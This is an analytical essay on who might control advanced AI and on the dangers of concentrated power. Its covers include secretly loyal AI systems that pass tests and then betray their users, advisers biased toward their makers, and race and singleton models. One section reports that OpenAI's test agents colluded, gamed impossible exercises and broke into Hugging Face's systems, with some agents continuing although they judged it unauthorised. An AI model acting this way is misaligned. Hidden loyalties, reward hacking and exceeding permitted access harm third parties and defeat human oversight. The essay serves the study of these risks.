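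An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve the law or its users but covertly advances the interests of one person or group. Whoever decides which behaviour to reward in training could include behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass every security test, then carry out a coup after the army deploys them.

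A simple calculation shows why such a system might pass. Suppose that it betrays its users in one situation out of a million, and that inspectors try 100,000 situations at random. The chance that they see even one betrayal is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 10 per cent

A plotter would also choose a trigger that inspectors could not easily reproduce in a test. But inspectors can search for the triggers a plotter would most likely want instead of testing at random, and they can also examine the training data and question the staff. The figure is therefore a reason to do more than sample a system's behaviour.

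Foreign governments or officials could make AI models secretly loyal to them, but Davidson and colleagues think that leaders inside AI projects pose the greatest risk, especially if they have already replaced their employees with loyal AI. A chief executive could then order his AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him without any other human knowing, and those models would help to design later ones. A few compromised models could supply an entire workforce, because a developer can run many copies of each. The plan is much harder if many people still write the training code and check each other's work.

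### Systems that only insiders can use

A small group could also gain power simply by keeping the best systems to itself. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares AI to the cars that police need to catch criminals in cars. Armies, auditors and software developers will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against other people's AI. If one company's systems became far better than everyone else's, the government would have to rely on that company for protection against the company itself.

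The company could sell the government AI systems that put the chief executive's orders above the official chain of command. Or it could sell nothing and privately use its AI to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Both possibilities depend on a much larger lead than any company had in June 2026, when Cotra estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another. She thinks a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI greatly accelerated AI research.

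Superior hacking could be another way to take over an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack can give the attacker control of a country's weapons, while other attacks can only disable them.

### The Apex AI scenario

80,000 Hours illustrates how these elements might combine with an invented story about a US company called Apex AI.

In 2029, Apex builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and progress becomes extremely fast. Competitors, some of them Chinese, reach the same point within months. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges all American AI development into Project Fortress, under a classified council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex uses its early lead to win three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

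By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. Ordinary citizens can use only limited versions of the best systems. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the combined firm 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict disaster if he does, and he drops the idea. Those models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, but less advanced systems cannot detect this. Citizens who ask their AI advisers, usually Apex or Paradox models, are told that the merger is good for the country.

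By 2035, the American economy has tripled in size while other countries' economies have stagnated. The executives could seize the council openly, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most of its proposals, evaluate the options and control what its other members see.

In the story, Apex uses no military force and announces no takeover. It never holds a majority on the council, and its influence comes from supplying the tools that the other members use to think. The story leaves open whether anyone at Apex ordered the bias. Elsewhere in the profile, Hadshar says that AI advisers might favour their makers because someone trained them to, or because nobody thought carefully about what the training would teach them. If the bias was accidental, the executives at first only benefited from an error, and they became usurpers when they noticed it and left it in place.

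The story's weakest point may be how easily rival companies, other members of the council, the armed forces and foreign governments give way. All of them stand to lose, and several have advanced AI of their own. Hadshar accepts that powerful people will fight hard to keep their power, and that taking over one institution could still leave someone a long way from controlling the world. She presents the story as one stylised possibility among many.

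### Which people, and how likely

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic counted AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, but ranked them below several kinds of government. Companies control large data centres and know best how to use their own models, and some reach enormous numbers of people every day, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Amodei admitted that it was awkward to write this about AI companies as the head of one.

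In a September CBS interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei said that he would prefer some form of joint oversight by several elected governments to control by one, which could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could". Obsolete, a newsletter that opposes building general AI, objects that companies are offering the public a say in how to use the technology after deciding for themselves to build it.

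*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November by a writer who posts as nonplus, puts the probability that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. More than half of this risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only an AI company leader add up to about 8 per cent. This figure is lower mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

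The wording leaves some doubt about whether the 8 per cent includes a company allied with a head of government. The explanation fits a company acting alone much better, since a company allied with the president does not have to get past him. If the figure covers only companies acting alone, AI companies play a part in considerably more than 8 per cent of the risk.

The 23 per cent figure also applies only if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 60 per cent chance of both would get 0.6 × 0.23, or about 14 per cent, from these routes.

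nonplus says openly that the ranges are wide and that the estimates mix gut feeling with a simple model, which itself takes more detailed gut estimates as inputs. A model can make such judgements consistent, but it cannot supply evidence that they lack. Suppose, for example, that a route needs four things to happen, and that the model multiplies their probabilities. If each is 50 per cent, the result is about 6 per cent, and if each is 60 per cent, it is about 13 per cent. Few people could say which of the two inputs was right for an event that has never happened. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the totals, because it rests on a reason that others can examine, namely that governments can stop companies more easily than companies can stop governments.

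Cotra's readers have raised the same point. One of them, Linch, replied to her essay that full or partial nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering a state. Linch thought a president's staff might then decide what values frontier models had, and that this would bring its own dangers of concentrated power.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much larger group, 272 experts, about this risk and 23 others over a shorter period, the next five years. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts judged how likely each risk was to cause harm at five levels of severity. The highest level, catastrophic, covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion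 in losses, or damage on the scale of civilisation to something intangible such as democratic norms.

The experts expected power centralisation to be among the five most severe risks if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. They put the chance that it would be catastrophic above 10 per cent even if governments and companies took practical measures to reduce it. Only four other risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The experts considered developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with AI risks in general, and users and the public most vulnerable to them. Davidson and colleagues would expect the people most likely to plot a seizure of power to be leaders of those same developers and governing bodies.

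These results do not confirm Forethought's figures. An economic loss of $100 billion is a far smaller event than 25 people taking control of the future, and five years is much shorter than the rest of the century. Saeri and colleagues warn that their averages reflect what experts believe, not tested frequencies, and that small changes to the severity scale could have moved some risks across the 10 per cent line. The power centralisation category also does not separate deliberate seizure from gradual concentration. The study therefore shows that many experts take concentrated power seriously, but not which route to it is most dangerous.

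### Intent that arrives late

People's motives can change when their opportunities do, so the structural view and the power-grab view may disagree less about motives than they seem to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their models internally, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to their company's next AI system. Even if nobody in the group planned to seize power at first, its members "could eventually begin to use the AI system to consolidate power", and a lack of oversight would give them the opportunity.

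A rough calculation shows how this could happen without any change in character. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, G what the person would gain from success, and L what he would lose by failing. A purely selfish person will try if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L)

If failure means prison or death and is nine times as bad as success is good, someone considering a seizure of power will try only when his chance of success is above 90 per cent. At 5 per cent he would not consider it, and might honestly say he never would. If AI raised his chance to 95 per cent, the same person would become dangerous. Many people would refuse at any odds, and the calculation doesn't measure how common they are among executives and presidents.

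Hadshar adds that good intentions may not last after a takeover, because a ruler who no longer needs anyone's support loses nothing by ignoring other people's interests when they become inconvenient. She also suspects that people willing to seize power tend to have other bad traits, although she acknowledges that someone might take it reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI.

A plot to seize power is harder to detect when the leader decides on it late. Outsiders might look for a leader who weakens the people able to remove him, but a leader who has no plan yet will show no such sign. By the time he has a plan, he may have already replaced those people with AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

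### Whether drift prepares the ground

The two views overlap when a government automates its police and army for ordinary reasons. It could adopt the systems that Kulveit and colleagues describe because they work well, without anyone plotting to seize power, and then find that it can predict protests and shut them down before they put any real pressure on it. A later ruler who wants to abuse his office would inherit a force that obeys him.

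According to 80,000 Hours, great wealth makes it easier to gain political influence and prepare a power grab, and control of a government or a leading company makes it easier to become rich. People who cannot find out what is happening are poorly placed to resist either a power grab or the concentration of wealth. The experts Hadshar consulted disagreed about which of these processes matters most.

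In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she described an outcome that is hard to assign to either view. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the most material benefits wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe. The oligarchs intend to have this control, but they may never seize it on any particular day. Stead and Hobbs avoid the difficulty by defining extreme concentration without reference to intent. Under their definition, somebody gains power through AI, that power severely disempowers most people, and the arrangement becomes too entrenched for anyone to contest or reverse.

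However, someone could seize power even if companies' goals had not drifted. A head of state already commands an army and could demand control of the army's new weapons while the economy still depended on human workers. A successful hacker would need even less preparation. A study of gradual drift would miss both cases, which is a good reason to treat deliberate seizure as a separate danger.

### Where the remedies differ

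Some measures would help in either case. If outsiders could see what a company's strongest models can do and how it uses them, they could more easily notice both a plot and a gradual change of purpose. Audits for secret loyalties could also uncover aims that the developer never intended.

Other measures address only one danger. Better investment terms might reduce the pressure on a company to neglect its mission, but they would not stop a president from demanding that military robots obey him personally. Conversely, a model could pass every loyalty test and obey every law while its owners lawfully automated most jobs and acquired most of the economy.

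Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also say governments should buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier, so that a single compromised model could not control everything. Cotra favours requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Both rules would need an outside party to check compliance. The sales rule would also make dangerous abilities available to buyers, and Hadshar would limit the most dangerous systems to trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors. The rule about obeying the law would offer little protection against a government that could rewrite the law.

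Government control is the most difficult case. Hibbard proposed it as a defence against companies with narrow aims, but Hadshar warns that closer oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. If the 8 per cent in Forethought's figures is the risk from company leaders acting alone, about 15 per cent remains for other routes. A state takeover of the industry that halved the company risk to 4 per cent but raised the rest by a third, to 20 per cent, would increase the total from 23 to 24 per cent. These effects are invented, but they illustrate how a measure can make companies much safer and still leave the public at slightly greater risk.

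Hadshar also thinks that efforts to prevent a deliberate seizure of power may encourage one. Detailed public discussion may give ambitious people ideas, and if everyone believes that everyone else is preparing to seize power, some may try to act first. She therefore prefers work that would be hard for a plotter to use, such as transparency rules and audits, to publishing detailed plans of attack.

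## The view that ownership matters little if the AI cannot be controlled

People who fear owners with narrow interests and people who fear a power grab both assume that a powerful AI will do roughly what its owner wants. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was wrong to assume this. If nobody knows how to make such an AI pursue a chosen goal, building one would lead to the same disaster whether the builder was a greedy company, an army or a charity.

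### "Nothing to fight over"

In his critique of 9 May 2003, Hibbard called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error, because powerful people would try to turn the arrival of superhuman AI to their own advantage. Yudkowsky replied the next day, "There is nothing to fight over."

He divided the possible builders into two groups. Some might understand AI well enough to give it any values they chose, including values that represented the whole species. He thought fair ways of doing this would be easy to devise once somebody had a working design. Everyone else would fail to give the AI the values they intended, because it "would not hear what they thought they had said", and would destroy the world by accident.

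He did not equate fair values with his own. He expected later generations to regard his society as barbaric, and he thought it would be deadly for any person or civilisation to make its morality permanent. In his view, the AI should be able to improve its morals as people do. If the builders committed to that, he wrote, no setting would remain that one group could adjust for its own benefit.

Yudkowsky agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. Enough computing power might let people produce a powerful AI by brute force, without understanding it, and they could not make it friendly that way. This fits today's methods fairly well, since training adjusts billions of numbers automatically and the developer cannot read the result. Step 1 of the argument about concentrated capacity therefore still matters on his view, because wealth can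 replace understanding, which is dangerous whatever the wealthy want.

The weak part of Yudkowsky's argument is his confidence in the people who do understand the subject. Someone who can give an AI fair values may not want to. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the subject would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or military power. He also thought such a person would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle in which two people who each pursue their own advantage both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He concluded that they would find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation.

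Neither reason applies to a company in which researchers understand the AI and executives decide what it is for. Two companies could also cooperate with each other at everyone else's expense. Yudkowsky's claim that no conflicts of interest would remain applies only if the builders have already committed to a fair method, which Hibbard doubted they would do.

### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought that Hibbard's politics rested on a different model of AI from his own. He listed six assumptions that he rejected but attributed to Hibbard, and Hibbard answered them on 11 May.

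| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Understanding the long-term effects of behaviour is a key part of intelligence. |
| An AI's power depends on the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same theory and type of AI. | Power depends on computing and on efficient algorithms, and nobody will be able to keep the essential algorithms secret from powerful organisations. |
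| No AI will rapidly improve itself, so there will be no "first" AI, and everyone's systems will advance at about the same rate. | He asked where this had come from, since his book discussed the training of young AIs and how AIs would evolve. |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and giving it a morality is easy. | He never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | Regulation will not be simple, but governments already regulate nuclear plants, and without regulation AI will be unsafe. |
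| Officials can identify choices in an AI's design on which developers and society disagree, and these conflicts matter more than differences in the developers' competence. | Some organisations will want AIs whose values, such as profit or military victory, make a large difference to everyone else. |

Hibbard disowned much of the list, and he had good reason to reject the fourth item. His argument assumes that an owner has a large influence on what the AI pursues, but not that this influence is easy to achieve or perfect.

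The third assumption hid a larger disagreement about how fast AI would develop. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, thought the key division was between people who expected a "hard takeoff", in which one system improves itself very rapidly after some radical insight, and people who expected gradual progress. Hibbard replied on 26 May that years or even decades would pass between the first intelligent machines and the period of very rapid growth. He accepted that regulation would come too late if everything happened too quickly for the public and governments to react.

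Yudkowsky also made a concession. He was not worried about the kind of AI that belonged to powerful organisations and had major social effects but could not rapidly improve itself. He said he might write off disputes over such programs as "ordinary politics". The two men were therefore partly arguing about different kinds of AI.

### An AI that maximises a share price

Giving an AI a selfish goal looks easier than giving it a generous one, because a share price is a single number, whereas the interests of humanity are vast and people disagree about them. One would therefore expect a company to build an AI that serves its shareholders long before anyone could build one that serves the public.

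Defenders of Yudkowsky's view reply that the company does not want a high share price for its own sake. A very capable AI that pursued only the price could break into the stock exchange's computers, enter an enormous figure, and then remove anyone who might correct it. The chief executive wanted the price to rise because customers liked the company's products, and he assumed the AI would leave the exchange, the shareholders and himself intact. To make an AI respect everything he assumed, its developers would have to solve most of the alignment problem. Making the AI serve everyone instead of the shareholders might then be a small change.

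This is a good reply to anyone who thinks greed offers a shortcut. Hibbard's fictional company Omniscience has an AI that pursues profit by any means it can get away with. The company is lucky that the AI keeps treating profit as something a business earns.

But if researchers learned how to align an AI to benefit everyone, its owner could just as easily make the same small change in reverse, replacing "everyone" with "the shareholders", and have a selfish AI that works. The share-price argument shows that ownership matters little before researchers solve alignment. Afterwards it matters a great deal, unless those who hold the solution have already bound themselves to use it fairly.

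### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky still holds the pessimistic half of his 2003 view. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, even if the builders mean well.

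Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), sets out the reasoning behind this view. Developers train an AI rather than design its behaviour line by line, so they cannot see what goals it has acquired. Training it to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to act as if it wants things. Its goals may differ from what its makers rewarded, much as evolution favoured people who survived and had children but produced a taste for ice cream. A superintelligence with such goals would have little reason to keep people around, and people would lose any conflict with it.

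*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the alignment problem insurmountable with anything like humanity's current knowledge and skill, though not impossible. It compares the problem to launching a space probe, where some defects appear only when nobody can reach the craft to repair it. Adler's review, which has the same title as the book, cites the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because testing on Earth could only approximate the conditions it met.

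Kraus thinks the difficulty of alignment remains an open question. Unlike evolution, AI companies have engineers who can stop the process, test the results and make changes. Developers might also use each generation of AI to help align the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any system able to solve alignment by itself would be too dangerous to trust, and that methods that work on a weak AI may fail on the first one strong enough to kill everyone. Kraus replies that they do not clearly explain why they expect such a sharp break between weak and strong systems. If abilities grow more smoothly, developers could discover many failures while they can still correct them.

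Yudkowsky's position on government has changed more than his position on ownership. He once challenged Hibbard to name one workable regulation, but he and Soares now propose a treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips worldwide and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

The change is less inconsistent than it looks. Yudkowsky's objection in 2003 was that he could not write rules that would make an AI project safe if the researchers did not already understand the problem. A ban avoids this difficulty because inspectors would have to find the large computers but not judge whether a design was friendly. Like Hibbard's plan, it depends on development needing so many chips that a project would be hard to hide.

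### AI that obeys well enough

Yudkowsky describes two groups of builders but leaves out a third possibility, an AI that nobody has deeply aligned but that follows its owner's instructions well enough to be useful. Such an AI might write propaganda, watch dissidents, or replace the staff who could have refused an order. It need not be perfectly reliable, since organisations have done great harm with human employees, who are not perfectly reliable either.

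Commercial pressure might produce this kind of AI, since customers pay for reliability but not for the safety of outsiders. The AI would then get better at serving its owner without becoming safer for the public.

How much ownership matters depends on how likely control is. Suppose that a developer has a chance *a* of controlling its AI, and that the public is left with nothing if it fails. If it succeeds, the result is worth 100 to the public under a public-spirited owner and *s* under a narrow one. Then:

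gain from replacing the narrow owner = a × (100 − s)

gain from raising a by 0.1 under the narrow owner = 0.1 × s

If a narrow owner would leave the public with 60% of the benefit it could have had (*s* = 60) and the chance of controlling the AI is only 0.1 (*a* = 0.1), a better owner adds 4 points to the expected benefit, and raising the chance of control by 0.1 adds 6. If *a* is 0.9, a better owner adds 36 and the same improvement in control still adds 6. But if the narrow owner would leave the public with only 10%, ownership matters more even when control is unlikely. With *a* at 0.1, a better owner then adds 9 and the improvement in control adds 1.

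The numbers are invented, and one improvement might be much harder to achieve than the other. But they show that anyone who thinks ownership matters little must believe both that control is unlikely and, less obviously, that a selfish owner would treat the rest of us tolerably well. A very rich owner could afford to, but the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggests that nobody should count on it.

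An obedient AI could also come before an uncontrollable one. Whoever owned the obedient one would help decide whether to build the next system, how long to test it, and whether to stop after a warning. Ownership would affect the chance of an accident, even if no one could control the final system. Hibbard's remark about "mildly selfish motives" fits this case. A company that wants only to release a product a few months before its rival may do less of the tedious work needed to keep control of it, even though it does not want to lose control.

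### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

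OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk.

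The makers of the exercises had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the exercises. But they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the answers, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the large, criminal-looking operation that the agents kept up for days could not have raised their scores.

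No owner wanted the attack. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others declined to take part. The outcome resembles Yudkowsky's warning on a small scale, because OpenAI asked for solutions to some exercises and got an attack on another company. Yudkowsky's example of mannequins that would have satisfied Hibbard's happiness rule describes the same kind of failure.

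The company's decisions also mattered. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), training had rewarded some of the agents' earlier attempts to cheat by probing the systems around them, and this may have made the research model more likely to do so again. The tests included 198 exercises, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also left off the protections it gives customers. It had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

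Staff had several earlier chances to stop. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI's August technical report says that a security alert on 27 June led responders to the ExploitGym tests, and that the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

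The incident poses a problem for the view that the owner is irrelevant. A more careful developer with the same models might well have prevented the attack, though one with nobler aims could still have suffered it if it had run the same tests in the same way. After the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise computer systems during these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The company made this measurement itself, with the benefit of hindsight. If the same reduction applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, or perhaps fewer, since agents recruited one another. The result also doesn't show whether similar measures would restrain a system far more capable than its makers.

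It is much less clear whether commercial pressure caused the accident. In its accounts, OpenAI does not name it as a cause. The company says it ran the tests to learn what its models could do and to design suitable safeguards, and that it switched off some protections because they would have hidden the models' full abilities. Security leaders did not grasp the message board's significance when they handled the July outage. A company in a hurry might restart tests two days after discovering a serious break-in, but so might one whose staff had mistaken a problem with the AI for an ordinary security fault.

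The outside investigators could not determine whether competition played a part. OpenAI set the dates they examined, and its response to the incident was outside their remit. They spent six days on its premises and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they said the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Settling the question would require the internal messages from late June and early July, including who wanted the tests to resume and what they expected to lose from a longer delay.

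## The view that one developer, or very few, would be safer

Competition gives every developer a reason to hurry, though nobody has established whether fear of a rival hurried OpenAI when it restarted those tests. Some writers conclude that the world would be safer with fewer developers, or even one. Most accept that this would concentrate power, but they think a careless race is the greater danger, or that governments could design a single project the public could trust.

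### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave this view a mathematical form. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

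The number *µ* measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If it is large, teams differ so much in capability that they gain little by dropping precautions. If it is close to zero, the most reckless team wins.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

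Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it, because its own success replaces a rival's. But if it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

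ε × s × e / µ = ε / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If *µ*/(*en*) is above 1, every team takes every precaution. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and with enmity (*e*). Adding teams raises the risk because each team is then less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own recklessness but gains as much as before from cutting corners.

### Two teams and five

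The model also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. In the second case, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. If it is ahead of the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to drop some precautions and overtake it.

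Armstrong and colleagues compared two teams with five. For *µ* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers now publish their test scores and sell their models to the public, so the bottom row probably describes them better.

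There are exceptions. At an enmity of 0.5, the table shows less risk when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. At an enmity of 1, the extra knowledge never reduces the risk. More teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

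The model assumes that a team taking every precaution is perfectly safe, which Yudkowsky would reject. If even the most careful team had only a 20 per cent chance of success, the teams would choose the same levels of safety as before, since the change affects them all equally, but the benefit of having fewer teams would be much smaller. With no knowledge and an enmity of 1, going from five teams to two would raise the chance of a good outcome from 4 to 10 per cent, instead of from 20 to 50 per cent.

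In *AI arms race*, on the forum LessWrong, a commenter raised a different objection with Armstrong. Teams may need to make their AI safe in some respects just to make it work, in which case precautions don't always slow them down. This is probably true of precautions that make the AI reliable, but less true of those that protect outsiders.

A bigger omission is that, in the model, only the teams have a stake in the result. A team that wins without a disaster has succeeded, even if it goes on to rule everybody else. The model gives a good reason to think that rivalry can cause accidents, but we can't use it to judge whether the public should want a single winner.

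### The singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already considered what a world with a single winner might look like. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation.

The definition of a singleton covers much more than dictatorship. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a superintelligent machine that kept the peace but went almost unnoticed. Even a moral code could qualify, if its followers favoured one another and it spread until anyone who ignored it was at a serious disadvantage. A company that dominated the American AI industry would not be a singleton while other states could still resist it.

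Bostrom wants a good singleton mainly because it could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races. It might also stop one state or small group from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else. A state or group with that lead could form its own singleton, but Bostrom thinks one formed before anyone had the lead could share the benefits more fairly. His argument supports agreeing on an authority in advance, but not a company that hopes to become the authority by gaining such a lead.

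The danger, Bostrom wrote, is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When one country among many adopts a ruinous system, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom also warned that a country could cause great harm by trying to create a singleton by force while others were strong enough to fight. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but did not assume it would be good.

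### Plans for a single project

Actual proposals are more modest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western AI companies. The partnership would build the largest computing clusters and train the strongest models, up to and including general AI.

The partners would start with a pilot, promising to buy the next generation of chips in advance and then training one frontier model on them. If that went well, they would do the same with each new generation, every year or two. Private companies would still be allowed to train frontier models, but chip designers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, until it moved on to the next generation. Licensed companies could adapt the finished models and sell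 access to them. Belfield accepts that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

He compares this allied project with a private one and a purely national one, and ranks the three on seven qualities:

| Qualities | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy; safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
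| Avoiding hostile races; keeping the peace; resisting misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven qualities, but the ranks are Belfield's own judgements and don't show how far apart the options are. The project ranks last on feasibility, and that deserves extra weight because a project that never starts has none of the other advantages. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost of an American aircraft, and notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

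He expects the US government to make the decisions, and to consult allies and companies without giving them a vote. They could still object or leave. Some allies would have leverage, because the chip industry depends on companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have meaningful influence over a few decisions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build general AI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having planned it, if AI began to improve AI extremely fast. Forethought would therefore prefer a coalition of democracies, under openly temporary rules.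 It calls the series work in progress and does not currently plan to take most of it further.

### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described to his staff three ways the race for advanced AI could end. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) says he did so at an internal meeting in the week of 13 October, while Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, describes the communication as a memo.

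One possibility was an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would audit the strongest systems before release and monitor the use of computing power worldwide. Another, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the leading laboratories into one organisation like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. A third, which he called the "Eliezer plan", would have one developer be the first to build an AI that could improve itself. That developer would use its growing economic power to cut its rivals off from GPUs, the chips that train AI models, or as Altman put it, "melt everyone else's GPUs".

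The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes Altman on single-company dominance: "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He reportedly preferred the international body and saw a merger as a possible alternative. The name "Eliezer plan" is a little unfair. As Antena 3 explains, Yudkowsky had given burning all GPUs as an example of what responsible developers might need to be able to do to stop dangerous ones. He now wants a treaty that would stop all developers.

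Altman has argued for an outside authority in public too. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief researcher, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. But The News reports that he also told staff the company must not lose ground to competitors. He could sincerely believe both things, because in the race model every team might prefer a rule that slowed everybody down and still lose by slowing down alone. A company also gives up nothing by favoring an outside authority until someone tries to create one. According to Infobae, OpenAI intends to decide within a year which path to support.

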